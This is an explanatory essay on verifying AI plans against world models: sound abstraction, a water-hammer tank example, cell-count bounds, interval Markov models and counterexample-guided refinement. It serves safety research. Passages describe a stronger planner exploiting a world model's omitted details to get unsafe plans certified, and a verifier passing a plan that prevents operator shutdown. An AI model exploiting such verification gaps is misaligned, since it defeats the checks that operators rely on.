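# World-model detail and the cost of verifying AI plans

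## What is checked, against what, and why detail matters

Model-based verification is a proposal for making powerful AI systems safe. An AI system suggests plans, and a separate procedure must prove that a plan's consequences are acceptable before anyone carries it out. The proof needs a mathematical description of the world, and someone has to decide how much of the world to include. Adding detail makes the description less likely to omit something that could go wrong, but it also makes the proof harder to produce, perhaps impractically so.

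The *planner* is the AI system that searches for and proposes plans. Its *capability* means how many plans it can search, how long those plans can be, and how well it finds the ones that score highest. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if someone carried out a plan. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves a plan meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

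### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts into a general framework. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They contribute a common definition for several research agendas that had arrived at similar designs. They claim no novelty for the architecture, which they trace to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon described in 1961.

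They start from the limits of testing. Tests can reveal unsafe behaviour, but passing them does not show that none exists. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also expect powerful AI to change its own surroundings, which would break the assumption, built into testing, that conditions after deployment will resemble those during the tests. Their standard comes from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

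Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

1. The safety specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
2. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof would do, and so would a bound on probability, an asymptotic guarantee or some comparable assurance.
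3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, "and if feasible conservatively overapproximated".

A model over-approximates when it allows more than can happen in the world, so it errs on the side of caution. The main example is human behaviour. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a person, but a modeller can list things the person might do and require the verifier to prove the plan safe for every one of them.

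In the formal definition, a world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. Because m returns a set rather than a single distribution, a modeller who is unsure can over-approximate by including more distributions. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a fixed plan is the simplest case. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an input, so the guarantee depends on how the modeller described the world in m.

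Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The low grades are kinds of testing, and they count only the top three as giving strong guarantees. At grade 8, the verifier can measure how much of the state space it has not yet covered after a finite run. At grade 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and a bound of zero is an outright proof. At grade 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. Even a grade of 10 does not show that the world model is right.

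### How much of the world goes in

World models have their own scale, which ranks approaches by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
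- Level 3: the world model consists of probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

This scale measures trustworthiness, not detail. An audited causal model at Level 3 can be crude or very detailed. One system can also have models at different levels, with strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people around it.

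The *detailed model* is the finest model available to the verifier, though it is still a model and not the world. A modeller makes a smaller *abstract model* by grouping the detailed model's states together or dropping some of its variables. The abstraction is *sound* if the abstract model allows every behaviour that the detailed model allows, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues write this condition as f∘a ⪯ a∘g, where f is the detailed dynamics, g the abstract dynamics and a the relation that links detailed states to abstract ones. Roughly, if you take a step in the detailed model and then translate the result, you reach a state that the abstract model already permitted. Soundness lets a safety proof in the abstract model carry over to the detailed one.

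The framework does not require a world model to be "complete" or fix how detailed it should be. The right level of abstraction depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. According to a footnote, a more abstract state space may make verification more tractable and some specifications easier to express, but it makes predictions less accurate. The authors do not estimate how much tractability is gained or how much accuracy is lost. They say that Level 4 would involve "immense computational complexity" and suggest easing it by building models out of modules, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. A year later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and noted that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

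Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed a programme around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One project it funded, by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex, concerns world models built from abstractions at several scales. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The programme then changed course. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon by default, so a dedicated machine-learning team looked much less valuable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has since put £22m into eight projects on AI-produced proofs for production software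 and hardware. ARIA's explanation concerns who should build the tools and doesn't settle whether anyone can model a physical or social setting in enough detail.

### A tank, a valve and a pipe

A small example shows what can go wrong. An AI system controls the valve on a pipe that feeds a water tank, and must fill the tank nearly to the brim as fast as possible. The tank overflows above 100 cm. Its owner wants no flooding, so the safety specification requires the water level to stay at or below 100 cm at all times. The world model tracks only the water level.

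A coarse model can make the verifier reject a safe plan. The detailed model records the exact water level, while an abstract model groups levels into ten-centimetre ranges and treats everything from 90 to 100 cm as one state. If the water is at 93 cm and a plan adds 4 cm, the detailed model puts the final level at 97 cm, which is safe. In the abstract model, the water could have started anywhere in the range, so it might end at 104 cm, above the 100 cm limit, and the verifier rejects the plan. This is a *false alarm*, a violation that occurs in the abstract model but not in the detailed one. Splitting the range at 96 cm removes the false alarm, because a tank in the lower part can take another 4 cm without passing 100 cm.

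A careless grouping can make the verifier approve unsafe plans. Suppose the modeller uses the midpoint to represent the whole range. A tank at 99 cm is then treated as if it were at 95, so adding 4 cm appears to bring it to 99, and the verifier passes a plan that makes the tank overflow. This abstract model is unsound. With a sound one, coarseness makes the verifier reject some good plans instead.

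The other gap has nothing to do with ranges. Moving water has momentum, and a valve that stops it suddenly sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, an effect that engineers call water hammer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Boundary Control for Water Hammer Suppression in Fluid Transmission Pipelines*, simulated it in a steel pipe 20 metres long and 10 cm across. They took a density of 1000 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1200 m/s and a flow of 2 m/s. For a stop that is effectively instantaneous, the rise in pressure is density times wave speed times change in flow speed:

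1000 × 1200 × 2 = 2,400,000 Pa = 24 bar

If the tank's pipe has the same dimensions and fails above its rated pressure of 16 bar, the surge alone from an instantaneous closure exceeds that rating by half. A closure is instantaneous if it takes less time than the wave takes to travel up the pipe and back, about a thirtieth of a second. If the valve instead slows the water evenly over ten seconds, the standard approximation for slow closure gives a pressure rise of about 0.04 bar, six hundred times less.

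Chen and colleagues compared several ways of closing the valve, scoring each by how far the pressure strayed from its target, so lower scores are better. Abrupt closure scored about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and steady closure about 75,000. The score raises deviations to the fourth power, so the ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in pressure. An optimiser whose model included the pressure equations found gentle closure schedules that did better still, scoring roughly 25,000 and 10,000 on the finest grid.

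The tank's planner uses a model that includes water level but not pressure, and its task rewards speed. A valve that closes evenly over ten seconds passes half as much water in that time as an open valve would. Leaving the valve open for five seconds and then shutting it at once therefore delivers the same amount of water five seconds sooner, so the planner will prefer this plan. The verifier correctly proves that the plan is safe in the model, but when the plan is carried out, the pipe bursts and the room floods. A plan like this, which is proved safe in the model but is unsafe in the world, is a *false pass*.

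### Coarseness and omission

The same plan would have passed even with finer ranges, such as water levels recorded to a thousandth of a millimetre. Pressure is an *omitted detail*, something that affects safety in the world but has no counterpart even in the detailed model.

Omitting a detail from the detailed model is different from dropping a variable only from the abstract model. Suppose the detailed model did include pressure and the specification forbade anything above 16 bar. A sound abstract model without the pressure variable would have to allow for any pressure, so the verifier would reject every plan that closes the valve, even gently. The owner would notice the rejections at once and could trace them to the missing variable. When the detailed model itself omits pressure, there are no such rejections, and the level-only system works smoothly until the pipe breaks.

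The obvious repair is to add pressure, but this makes the model larger. Chen and colleagues cut their pipe into as many as 24 segments and tracked pressure and flow speed in each, which takes 48 numbers where the tank's level needed one. The richer model can still be too coarse. With the simpler of their two families of closing schedules, the best score they found fell from about 65,000 with 16 segments to about 25,000 with 24, so the result still depended heavily on how finely they cut the pipe. Their equations also neglect viscosity, turbulence and changes of temperature. These omissions are probably harmless for this purpose, though that judgement comes from outside the model.

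The level-only tank does not meet the framework's third criterion for a guaranteed safe system, because its world model omits burst pipes, which plainly matter to an owner who wants no flooding. The definition therefore still holds, but someone has to certify that the world model leaves out nothing important, and that is the hard part. The verifier cannot help, because it takes the world model as given. Water hammer is easy to account for, since engineers have had a theory of it since the nineteenth century, and a competent Level 3 audit ought to catch its omission. A Level 4 proof would catch it too, because the level-only model assumes that whatever flows through the pipe ends up in the tank, and no one could derive that from fluid mechanics for a pipe that can burst. Even then, the laws of physics do not supply the pipe's rating. Dalrymple and colleagues make the corresponding point about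 toxic molecules, whose effects depend on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone.

Effects that no engineer has yet written down are a harder case, and they matter more as planners improve. A planner with a weak search might use the level-only model for years without harm, because every plan it finds happens to close the valve slowly. A planner with a stronger search could use the same flawed model and find a plan that closes the valve fast enough to burst the pipe.

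This raises the questions of whether coarse models let dangerous plans through, whether they let more through as planners become more capable, and whether refinement stays practical over the same range. The main technique for keeping refinement practical is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), which starts from a coarse model and adds detail only where a false alarm shows the need. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, developers could check each new AI system at a much lower marginal cost. They also note that approving plans for shorter periods leaves less to verify. The lower marginal cost depends on the world model staying adequate from one planner to the next. If each stronger planner finds plans that depend on another variable, as the fast valve depended on pressure, developers will have to redo part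 of the modelling each time.

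## Theorems on what a coarse model proves and what finer detail costs

If a plan is safe in a sound abstract model, it is also safe in the detailed one. The proof takes only a few lines and works however coarse the abstraction is. The results on how many abstract states a proof needs are harder to summarize, because the number depends on how many variables the system has, how quickly small differences grow, and how long the plan runs.

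### Why a safety proof carries over

When the modeller groups detailed states into *cells*, the abstraction is sound if it meets three conditions:

1. If the detailed model can start in some state, the abstract model can start in that state's cell.
2. If an action can take the detailed model from state x to state x′, the same action can take the abstract model from the cell of x to the cell of x′.
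3. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state.

The second condition is the *simulation condition*. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the formula f∘a ⪯ a∘g reduces to this condition when the models contain no probabilities.

If a plan is unsafe in the detailed model, some run of states x₀, x₁, …, xₖ starts in a permitted start state and ends in an unsafe state. Replacing each state with its cell gives a violation in the abstract model, because the first cell is a permitted start (condition 1), the abstract model allows every move from one cell to the next (condition 2), and the last cell is unsafe (condition 3). So if the verifier shows that the abstract model has no violations, the detailed model has none either.

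*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step squares it. The abstract model divides this range into five cells of width 0.2. Squaring the numbers from 0.6 to 0.8 gives results from 0.36 to 0.64, so the model must allow moves from that cell to itself and to the two cells below it. No cell below 0.8 has a move to the top cell, which proves that the system stays below 0.8 from any of the infinitely many starting points below 0.8.

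The same five cells also produce false alarms. A system that starts between 0.6 and 0.8 is always below 0.64 after one step, but the abstract model allows anything up to 0.8. If the specification set a limit of 0.7 after the first step, the verifier would report a violation that cannot happen. If one cell covered the whole range, the model would still be sound, but the verifier could rule nothing out and would reject every plan.

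Coarseness alone therefore can't cause a false pass. If one occurs, either the detailed model omits something, as the water tank's model omitted pressure, or it gets something wrong, or one of the three conditions has failed. The tank's midpoint model breaks condition 2 because it has no move from the 90–100 cm cell to an overflow.

Plans that depend on observations can break the same condition in a less obvious way. If a controller closes the valve at exactly 95 cm, the valve is open in some states of the 90–100 cm cell and shut in others. A sound abstract model has to allow both. Assigning one action to the whole cell would simplify the model, but a proof about that model would not establish anything about the real controller.

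### Properties that do not carry over

The argument applies to requirements that every run must meet. A sound abstract model has all the runs of the detailed model and perhaps some extra ones, so any violation in the detailed model also appears in the abstract one. But if the requirement is that some run *exists*, an extra run can satisfy it in the abstract model even when no run of the detailed model does.

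In the squaring example, the abstract model can move from the 0.6–0.8 cell back to itself indefinitely, so the system appears able to stay above 0.6 forever. This is impossible in the detailed model, where a start at 0.79 leads to about 0.62 and then 0.39.

Some natural specifications in AI safety have this form. "An operator can still shut the system down" is a claim that a shutdown run exists from every point in the plan. In a sound abstract model, that run may be one of the extra runs that the real system lacks, so the verifier could pass a plan that prevents shutdown. To prove such a claim, the modeller needs an approximation in the opposite direction, which includes a move between cells only if every detailed state in the first cell can make that move. A specification that mixes both kinds of claim needs both approximations.

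A claim about progress, such as "the tank eventually fills," concerns every run, so a proof in the abstract model would carry over. But the abstract model may contain a loop like the one in the 0.6–0.8 cell, and then the claim can't be proved in that model even if it is true of the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" more broadly than specialists in formal methods do. Their specifications may include counterfactual questions and *hyperproperties*, which compare several runs. The simple theorem covers specifications that only forbid certain runs or combinations of runs, but not those that require every run to have a suitable partner, since the partner might exist only in the abstract model.

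### People as sets of possible behaviours

Over-approximation also lets a modeller include things that nobody can predict. Dalrymple and colleagues represent a person by a set of possible behaviours because, they say, an accurate and readable model of a person would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. The verifier must account for every behaviour in the set, however unlikely.

A simple calculation shows how much precision this loses. Suppose a warehouse robot shares the floor with a worker who can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction. After one second the worker could be anywhere in a circle of about 7 square metres. After ten seconds the circle covers about 700 square metres. To guarantee no contact, a ten-second plan has to keep the robot outside the circle as it grows, and few warehouses have room for that. Parking the robot would not help, because the worker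 might walk into it.

The modeller could assume that the worker stays on a marked walkway. The robot can then use most of the floor again, but if the worker steps off the walkway, the proof no longer applies and the result may be a false pass. A compromise is to give a range for the probability that the worker leaves the walkway in any second, for example between 0 and 0.01. The framework's world models permit this because they return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The upper limit of 0.01 then needs supporting evidence, including for situations that a new plan might create.

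Shorter approvals help more. If the verifier approves one second at a time and then observes the worker again, it only has to account for the 7-square-metre circle. Each approved second must end in a position from which the robot can still act safely, and the specification must define what counts as safe when a person walks into a stationary machine.

### How many cells a proof needs

Water levels, positions and temperatures vary continuously, so the modeller has to decide how finely to divide them. For systems with random disturbances, the error this introduces has an explicit bound. *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2013) presents this bound, drawing on earlier work by Abate and colleagues, and then refines it.

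The task is to find the probability that a system stays inside a safe region for N steps. Their procedure cuts the region into cells, picks one representative point in each, and calculates the probability of moving from that point into every other cell. The result is a finite *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Using a single point for a whole cell is the same shortcut that made the tank's midpoint model unsound. Here it is legitimate because the error has a known limit:

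|p − p̂| ≤ N × h × V × δ

The detailed model gives the safety probability p and the Markov chain gives p̂. V is the volume of the safe region and δ is the diameter of the largest cell. The smoothness constant h is defined so that if two starting points are a distance d apart, their probability densities for the next state differ by at most h × d at any point in the region.

The proof adds up the errors one step at a time:

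1. Two points in the same cell are at most δ apart, so their next-state densities differ by at most hδ at each point in the safe region. Over the whole region, that changes the probability of staying safe by at most hVδ.
2. Replacing the true state with the cell's representative point therefore adds an error of at most hVδ at each step.
3. Errors from later steps do not grow when the calculation works backwards through the plan, because each step takes a weighted average of them and the weights sum to at most 1.
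4. The total over N steps is at most NhVδ.

A verifier that uses the chain can subtract this error limit from the chain's safety probability. If the chain gives 0.995 and the limit is 0.01, the detailed model's safety probability is at least 0.985.

For a plan of 10 steps in a unit cube with h = 1, an error of 0.1 requires δ = 0.01. If we ignore the difference between a cell's side and its diagonal, this means 100 cells along each axis, or 10⁶ in total. Reducing the error to 0.01 requires 1,000 cells along each axis, or 10⁹ in total.

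A single model of six variables needs 100⁶ = 10¹² cells to keep the error to 0.1. If the variables form two groups of three that do not affect each other, the modeller can build a separate model for each group, with 10⁶ cells each and 2 × 10⁶ in total. Each model may be off by 0.1, so the combined error could reach 0.2. Keeping the total error to 0.1 means halving the error of each model, which raises the count to 1.6 × 10⁷ cells, still tens of thousands of times fewer than the single model needs. Engineers would have to determine whether real systems divide this neatly.

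The bound also implies that a plan ten times as long needs cells one-tenth as wide for the same error, so the number of cells grows a thousandfold in three dimensions and a millionfold in six. Verification therefore takes more computation when a planner can search longer plans, even if the world model has no new variables.

### When the constants are put back

Setting h = 1 makes the problem look easier than it is. If the random disturbances are small, the next state is concentrated in a small region and its density changes steeply with the starting point, so h is large. Adding variables also tends to raise h.

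Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar (2015), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes*, analysed a linear system in which each variable depends only on itself and the one before it. The safe region runs from −1 to 1 along each axis, the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2, the plan has 10 steps, and the permitted error is 0.2. The usual bound grows by a factor of about four with each added variable. With four variables, a uniform grid needs 2.9 × 10⁵ divisions along each axis, and its transition table has 4.8 × 10⁴³ entries, one for each pair of cells, which is more than any computer could store.

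Their alternative keeps a separate table for each variable, listing only the variables that directly influence it. A model with this structure is a *dynamic Bayesian network*. It needs 8,500 divisions along each axis and 1.8 × 10¹² entries in total. (The paper puts this at about 8 gigabytes, which looks too low. At eight bytes an entry it would be about 14 terabytes.)

| Variables | Entries stored, separate tables | Operations, separate tables | Operations, single joint model |
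|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹² | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 8 | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹²⁹ |

The compact description saves a great deal, but mostly in storage. Going from four variables to eight multiplies the stored entries by about 23 and the operations by about 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the four-variable check would take about an hour and the eight-variable check about 10¹⁵ years. Although the system has a simple structure, the calculation still has to combine all the variables to find the probability that they all stay safe, so a compact description does not guarantee a quick proof.

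*FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a software tool that builds these abstractions automatically. When the model has a choice of actions, the tool also divides the range of actions into cells, which raises the error per step to 2(hₛδₛ + hᵤδᵤ)V, where s and u refer to states and actions. A verifier that receives one fixed plan can avoid this added error because the plan specifies the action at every step. It then has to calculate new transitions for each plan, which is reasonable unless the planner proposes a great many plans.

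The guarantee weakens quickly in the tool's own examples. To control the temperature of one room over three steps, the paper sets the permitted error at 0.5. For two rooms it sets the error at 12, so that the cells are large enough to see in a figure. Since a probability cannot be off by more than 1, a limit of 12 guarantees nothing. A meaningful guarantee would require a much finer grid, and so more computation.

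### Can adaptive grids avoid the growth?

A uniform grid wastes cells wherever the system behaves smoothly. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate therefore replaced the single constant h with a local one for each pair of cells. Their algorithm starts from a coarse grid, finds the cell that contributes the largest error, cuts it in half along its longest side and repeats until the total error is small enough.

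The tests compared the adaptive and uniform grids on randomly generated linear systems with two, three and four variables, over 10 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The adaptive grid always needed fewer cells but took longer to build, because splitting one cell can change the error estimates of all the others. A second adaptive version used looser estimates and split many cells at once. It produced more cells than the first but ran faster on large problems. The comparison of the two adaptive versions went up to six variables, where the permitted errors ranged from 0.3 to 1.

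Halving a cell along every axis still produces 2ⁿ smaller cells when there are n variables, so adaptive grids postpone the growth and do not remove it. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show that for one class of systems no cleverer division can remove it either. They treat an abstraction as a form of lossy compression, like a compressed photograph. The number of cells measures the size of the file, and the error is the distance between the system's true path and the farthest path that the abstract model allows. For a fixed number of variables and steps, they prove that the number of cells must be at least

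C × (1/r)ⁿ

where r is the root-mean-square error, n is the number of variables and C depends on the system, n and the length of the run. The result applies to any division into cells, uniform or adaptive.

The result covers only deterministic systems with no choice of actions, and it concerns accuracy averaged over all starting points. A safety proof seldom needs accuracy everywhere. If the plan stays well away from the safety limit, a very rough model may be enough.

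One of their examples is a system that always moves towards a resting point, with some measure of its distance shrinking by at least half at each step. If the space is divided into 20 nested rings and a centre, the abstract model needs only inward moves, and over a long run the mean squared error falls to about four millionths of the squared radius. This takes 21 cells whether the system has three variables or three thousand. The averaging hides the early steps, when the abstract model locates the system poorly. To prove only that the system never leaves the outermost ring, two cells are enough, one inside and one outside.

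The other extreme is a system that doubles a number at each step and keeps only the fractional part, so any small difference between two starting points also doubles at each step. Their formula implies that each further step roughly doubles the number of cells required for a given accuracy. Their lower bound is within a factor of two of the best achievable error for this system, so the proof method accounts for little of that growth.

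The work of verifying a plan therefore depends on how the system behaves over the plan's length, as well as on how many variables the world model has. Where disturbances die away, a longer plan adds almost no work. Under the general bound for noisy systems, each axis must be divided more finely in proportion to the plan's length. Where small differences keep doubling, lengthening the plan soon makes verification impractical.

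### Interval Markov models

A Markov chain with one representative point per cell needs a separate error term. An *interval Markov model* instead records, for each pair of cells, the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second, over all the detailed states in the first cell. The verifier assumes the worst values that the intervals allow, so its result is a sound lower bound on the probability of safety. With a choice of actions, the model becomes an *interval Markov decision process*.

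Suppose that from any point in a cell, the chance of leaving the safe region at the next step is between 0.01 and 0.03. If the system stays in that cell for 10 steps, the probability of remaining safe is between 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74 and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. These bounds prove a specification that requires 0.7 and refute one that requires 0.95. A requirement of 0.85 falls between them, so someone has to split the cell and calculate narrower intervals to decide it. The software in *StocHy* (2019) automates this by splitting the cells with the largest errors until no cell's error exceeds a chosen limit. Exact answers cannot be computed in general, because the underlying problem is undecidable for systems that mix continuous, discrete and random behaviour.

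Intervals also lose information about how outcomes are linked. For example, two adjacent unsafe cells may each have an interval of 0 to 0.05, even though the combined chance of landing in them is at most 0.05 from any starting point. A verifier using only these intervals must allow for a total of 0.10. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes a remedy from earlier work that also bounds the probability of entering a group of cells. This would restore the 0.05 limit here without adding cells. However, the paper finds that existing methods often work only for particular kinds of system, and that growth in the number of states limits their speed and accuracy.

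A proof does not always need finer cells. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) points out that methods relying on fine grids can overlook qualitative features such as *absorbing states*, which a system never leaves once it enters them. If the chance of leaving a safe region is exactly zero, a system in that region stays safe forever. If the model only bounds that chance between zero and one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of safety falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Narrowing the interval does not fix this unless its upper bound reaches exactly zero.

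Establishing that a transition probability is exactly zero is harder when the model comes from data. For linear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with enough sampled runs, every transition probability is either exactly zero or has an interval that excludes zero, so the model distinguishes impossible transitions from rare ones. For unknown nonlinear systems, the paper's result requires an upper limit on how sharply the system's response can change. The samples alone cannot supply that limit, since a sharp change could lie between any two of them. The modeller has to get it from physics or engineering, or assume it.

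### From the model to the world

All these bounds compare an abstract model with a detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple rule for the remaining step, from the detailed model to the world. Suppose a plan has n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved the plan safe in the model, then it is safe in the world with probability at least

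(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this gives about 0.905. The proof therefore does not rule out an almost 10% chance of failure, even though the model is right 99.99% of the time. To reach 0.999 over the same plan, ε would have to be about one in a million.

The rule multiplies the chances of getting through each step without an error, so the error bound ε has to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. If the bound only holds for each step taken separately, and errors may cluster, the guarantee is 1 − nε. That is 0.900 in this example, so dependence between steps hardly matters here.

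Suppose again that the verifier establishes a safety probability of at least 0.985 in the detailed model, after allowing 0.01 for the size of the cells. Subtracting the 0.095 chance of a modelling error leaves 0.89. Cutting the cell error to 0.001 would raise this bound to 0.899, but would take a thousand times as many cells in three dimensions. Once the cells are reasonably small, most of the risk comes from ε, which a finer grid does not reduce.

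Estimating ε is harder. If a developer compared the model with the world at 30,000 randomly chosen steps and found no errors, that would support ε ≤ 0.0001 with about 95% confidence, but only for steps like those in the sample. For the water tank, 30,000 records of slow valve closures would suggest that the model is excellent. But if the planner chooses to shut the valve at once, the model is certain to be wrong at the step that matters. For that plan ε is 1 and the guarantee is zero, even though the average error rate is still tiny.

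Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, raises the same difficulty for agents that learn their own world models. Current estimates of abstraction error often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored every state, and neither assumption holds once the agent changes its behaviour. In Delgrange's hypothetical example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor finds a rarely used shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Because the data include none of the forklifts that drive there, the robot's model predicts that the route is safe.

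The cell-count theorem does not have this weakness, because its smoothness constant holds for every state in the safe region and so covers whichever path the system takes. To do the same, ε would have to bound the model's error for every state and action the planner could choose, including those nobody has tried. As the planner's search gets stronger, an average error becomes a worse substitute for this bound. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as new data arrive and having the verifier treat poorly explored routes as uncertified. The robot would then have to stay in the main corridor until someone had collected enough data about the shortcut, even if the shortcut was safe.

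## Refinement by counterexample and its proven limits

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) splits a cell only after it has caused a false alarm, so it can avoid adding cells where the plan never goes. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed the method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) for hardware designs with too many states to check directly. The journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), contains the full proofs.

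### The loop

Applied to a plan, the method runs as follows:

1. Build a coarse but sound abstract model.
2. Check the plan in that model. If there is no violation, the plan is safe in the detailed model too, and the loop ends.
3. If there is a violation, take the sequence of cells that leads to it, which is the counterexample, and replay it in the detailed model. Start with all the permitted start states in the first cell, work out where the plan can take them in one step, keep only the states that land in the second cell, and carry on along the sequence.
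4. If any states survive to the last cell, the violation is real. Reject the plan.
5. If no states survive, the violation was a false alarm. Go back to the last cell that still had survivors. Those survivors are *dead ends*, because the plan can reach them but can't take them into the next cell. The same cell must also contain *bad states*, which do lead into the next cell but which the replay never reached.
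6. Split that cell so that no part of it holds both dead ends and bad states, and return to step 2.

The replay takes much less computation than checking the whole detailed model, because it follows a single sequence of cells. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) points out that the replay is often possible even when the detailed model has infinitely many states.

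Checking a claim about progress, such as that a traffic light always returns to red, requires a longer replay. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, the light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstract model merges green and yellow into one cell called "go", it allows the light to stay in "go" forever, so the claim appears to fail. An endless run can't be replayed in full, but a limited number of rounds is enough. If some cell in the repeating part contains m detailed states, any run that goes round m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and so contains a real loop. The "go" cell has two states, so the verifier needs to replay at most three rounds. The light turns red before the third, which shows that the endless run is impossible, so the verifier splits green from yellow.

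Building the abstract model can take a lot of computation. The usual shortcut is to abstract each component separately and then combine the results. This adds behaviours that would not appear if the whole system were abstracted at once. In another example, these extra behaviours make it look as though a car can drive through a red light. The replay exposes such false alarms as it does the others.

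### Two fills, then a third

Suppose the verifier starts with three cells for the water tank: levels below 50 cm, levels from 50 to 100 cm, and overflow. The plan starts at 40 cm and adds 20 cm twice. In the detailed model, the level rises to 60 cm and then 80 cm, which is safe.

In the abstract model, one fill can move a tank from the lower cell to the upper cell. A tank in the upper cell could be at 95 cm, so the next fill may cause an overflow. The counterexample is lower, upper, overflow. In the replay, the tank starts at 40 cm and the first fill raises it to 60 cm, which is in the upper cell, but the second raises it to 80 cm without overflowing. The level of 60 cm is therefore a dead end, and the bad states are those above 80 cm, from which another 20 cm would actually cause an overflow.

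The verifier splits the upper cell at 80, keeping 80 itself in the lower part. Two fills from below 50 can now reach the top cell but can't go beyond it, so the plan passes after one split.

A third fill takes the level to exactly 100 cm, which the specification still permits. The four-cell model gives a new false alarm, in which the tank goes from the lowest cell to the 50–80 cell, then the top cell, then overflow. The replay fails in the 50–80 cell, because the true level there is 60 and a fill adds 20, giving 80, just short of the top cell. The bad states are the levels above 60, so the verifier splits the cell at 60. The next false alarm starts in the lowest cell, where levels above 40 could reach the part above 60 in one fill, so the verifier splits that cell at 40. The plan then passes. It finishes closer to the limit than the shorter plan and needs six cells instead of four.

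### What the theorems guarantee

Clarke and colleagues prove that the refinement loop always ends with the right answer if the detailed model has finitely many states and any violation of the specification takes the form of a single path or a path ending in a cycle. Each split adds one cell and no cell can be empty, so a model with N detailed states and k initial cells allows at most N − k splits.

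The loop is only worth running if it usually stops early, because in the worst case it rebuilds the detailed model completely. If the tank's level is measured in whole centimetres, the detailed model has 102 states: 101 safe levels and an overflow state. Starting from 3 cells, the loop can make at most 99 splits. If each check takes time proportional to the number of cells, running every check from 3 cells to 102 takes about 5,250 units of work, compared with 102 for checking the detailed model once.

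For larger models, the limit is too high to be useful in practice, since fifty yes-or-no variables give about 10¹⁵ states. Tools can often represent large sets of states compactly, but Clarke and colleagues note that compact representation doesn't improve the worst case and makes performance hard to predict.

Choosing where to split is also hard. With one variable, the verifier can put the dead ends in one cell and the bad states in another. With several variables, the method groups the values of each variable, or of each small cluster of related variables, and every combination of groups becomes a cell, so one grouping affects many states. Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables of three values each, in which one way of separating the dead ends from the bad states makes six new cells and another makes four. They prove that finding the separation with the fewest cells is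 *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof shows that a fast method for finding the best split could also divide a social network into the fewest groups in which everyone knows everyone else.

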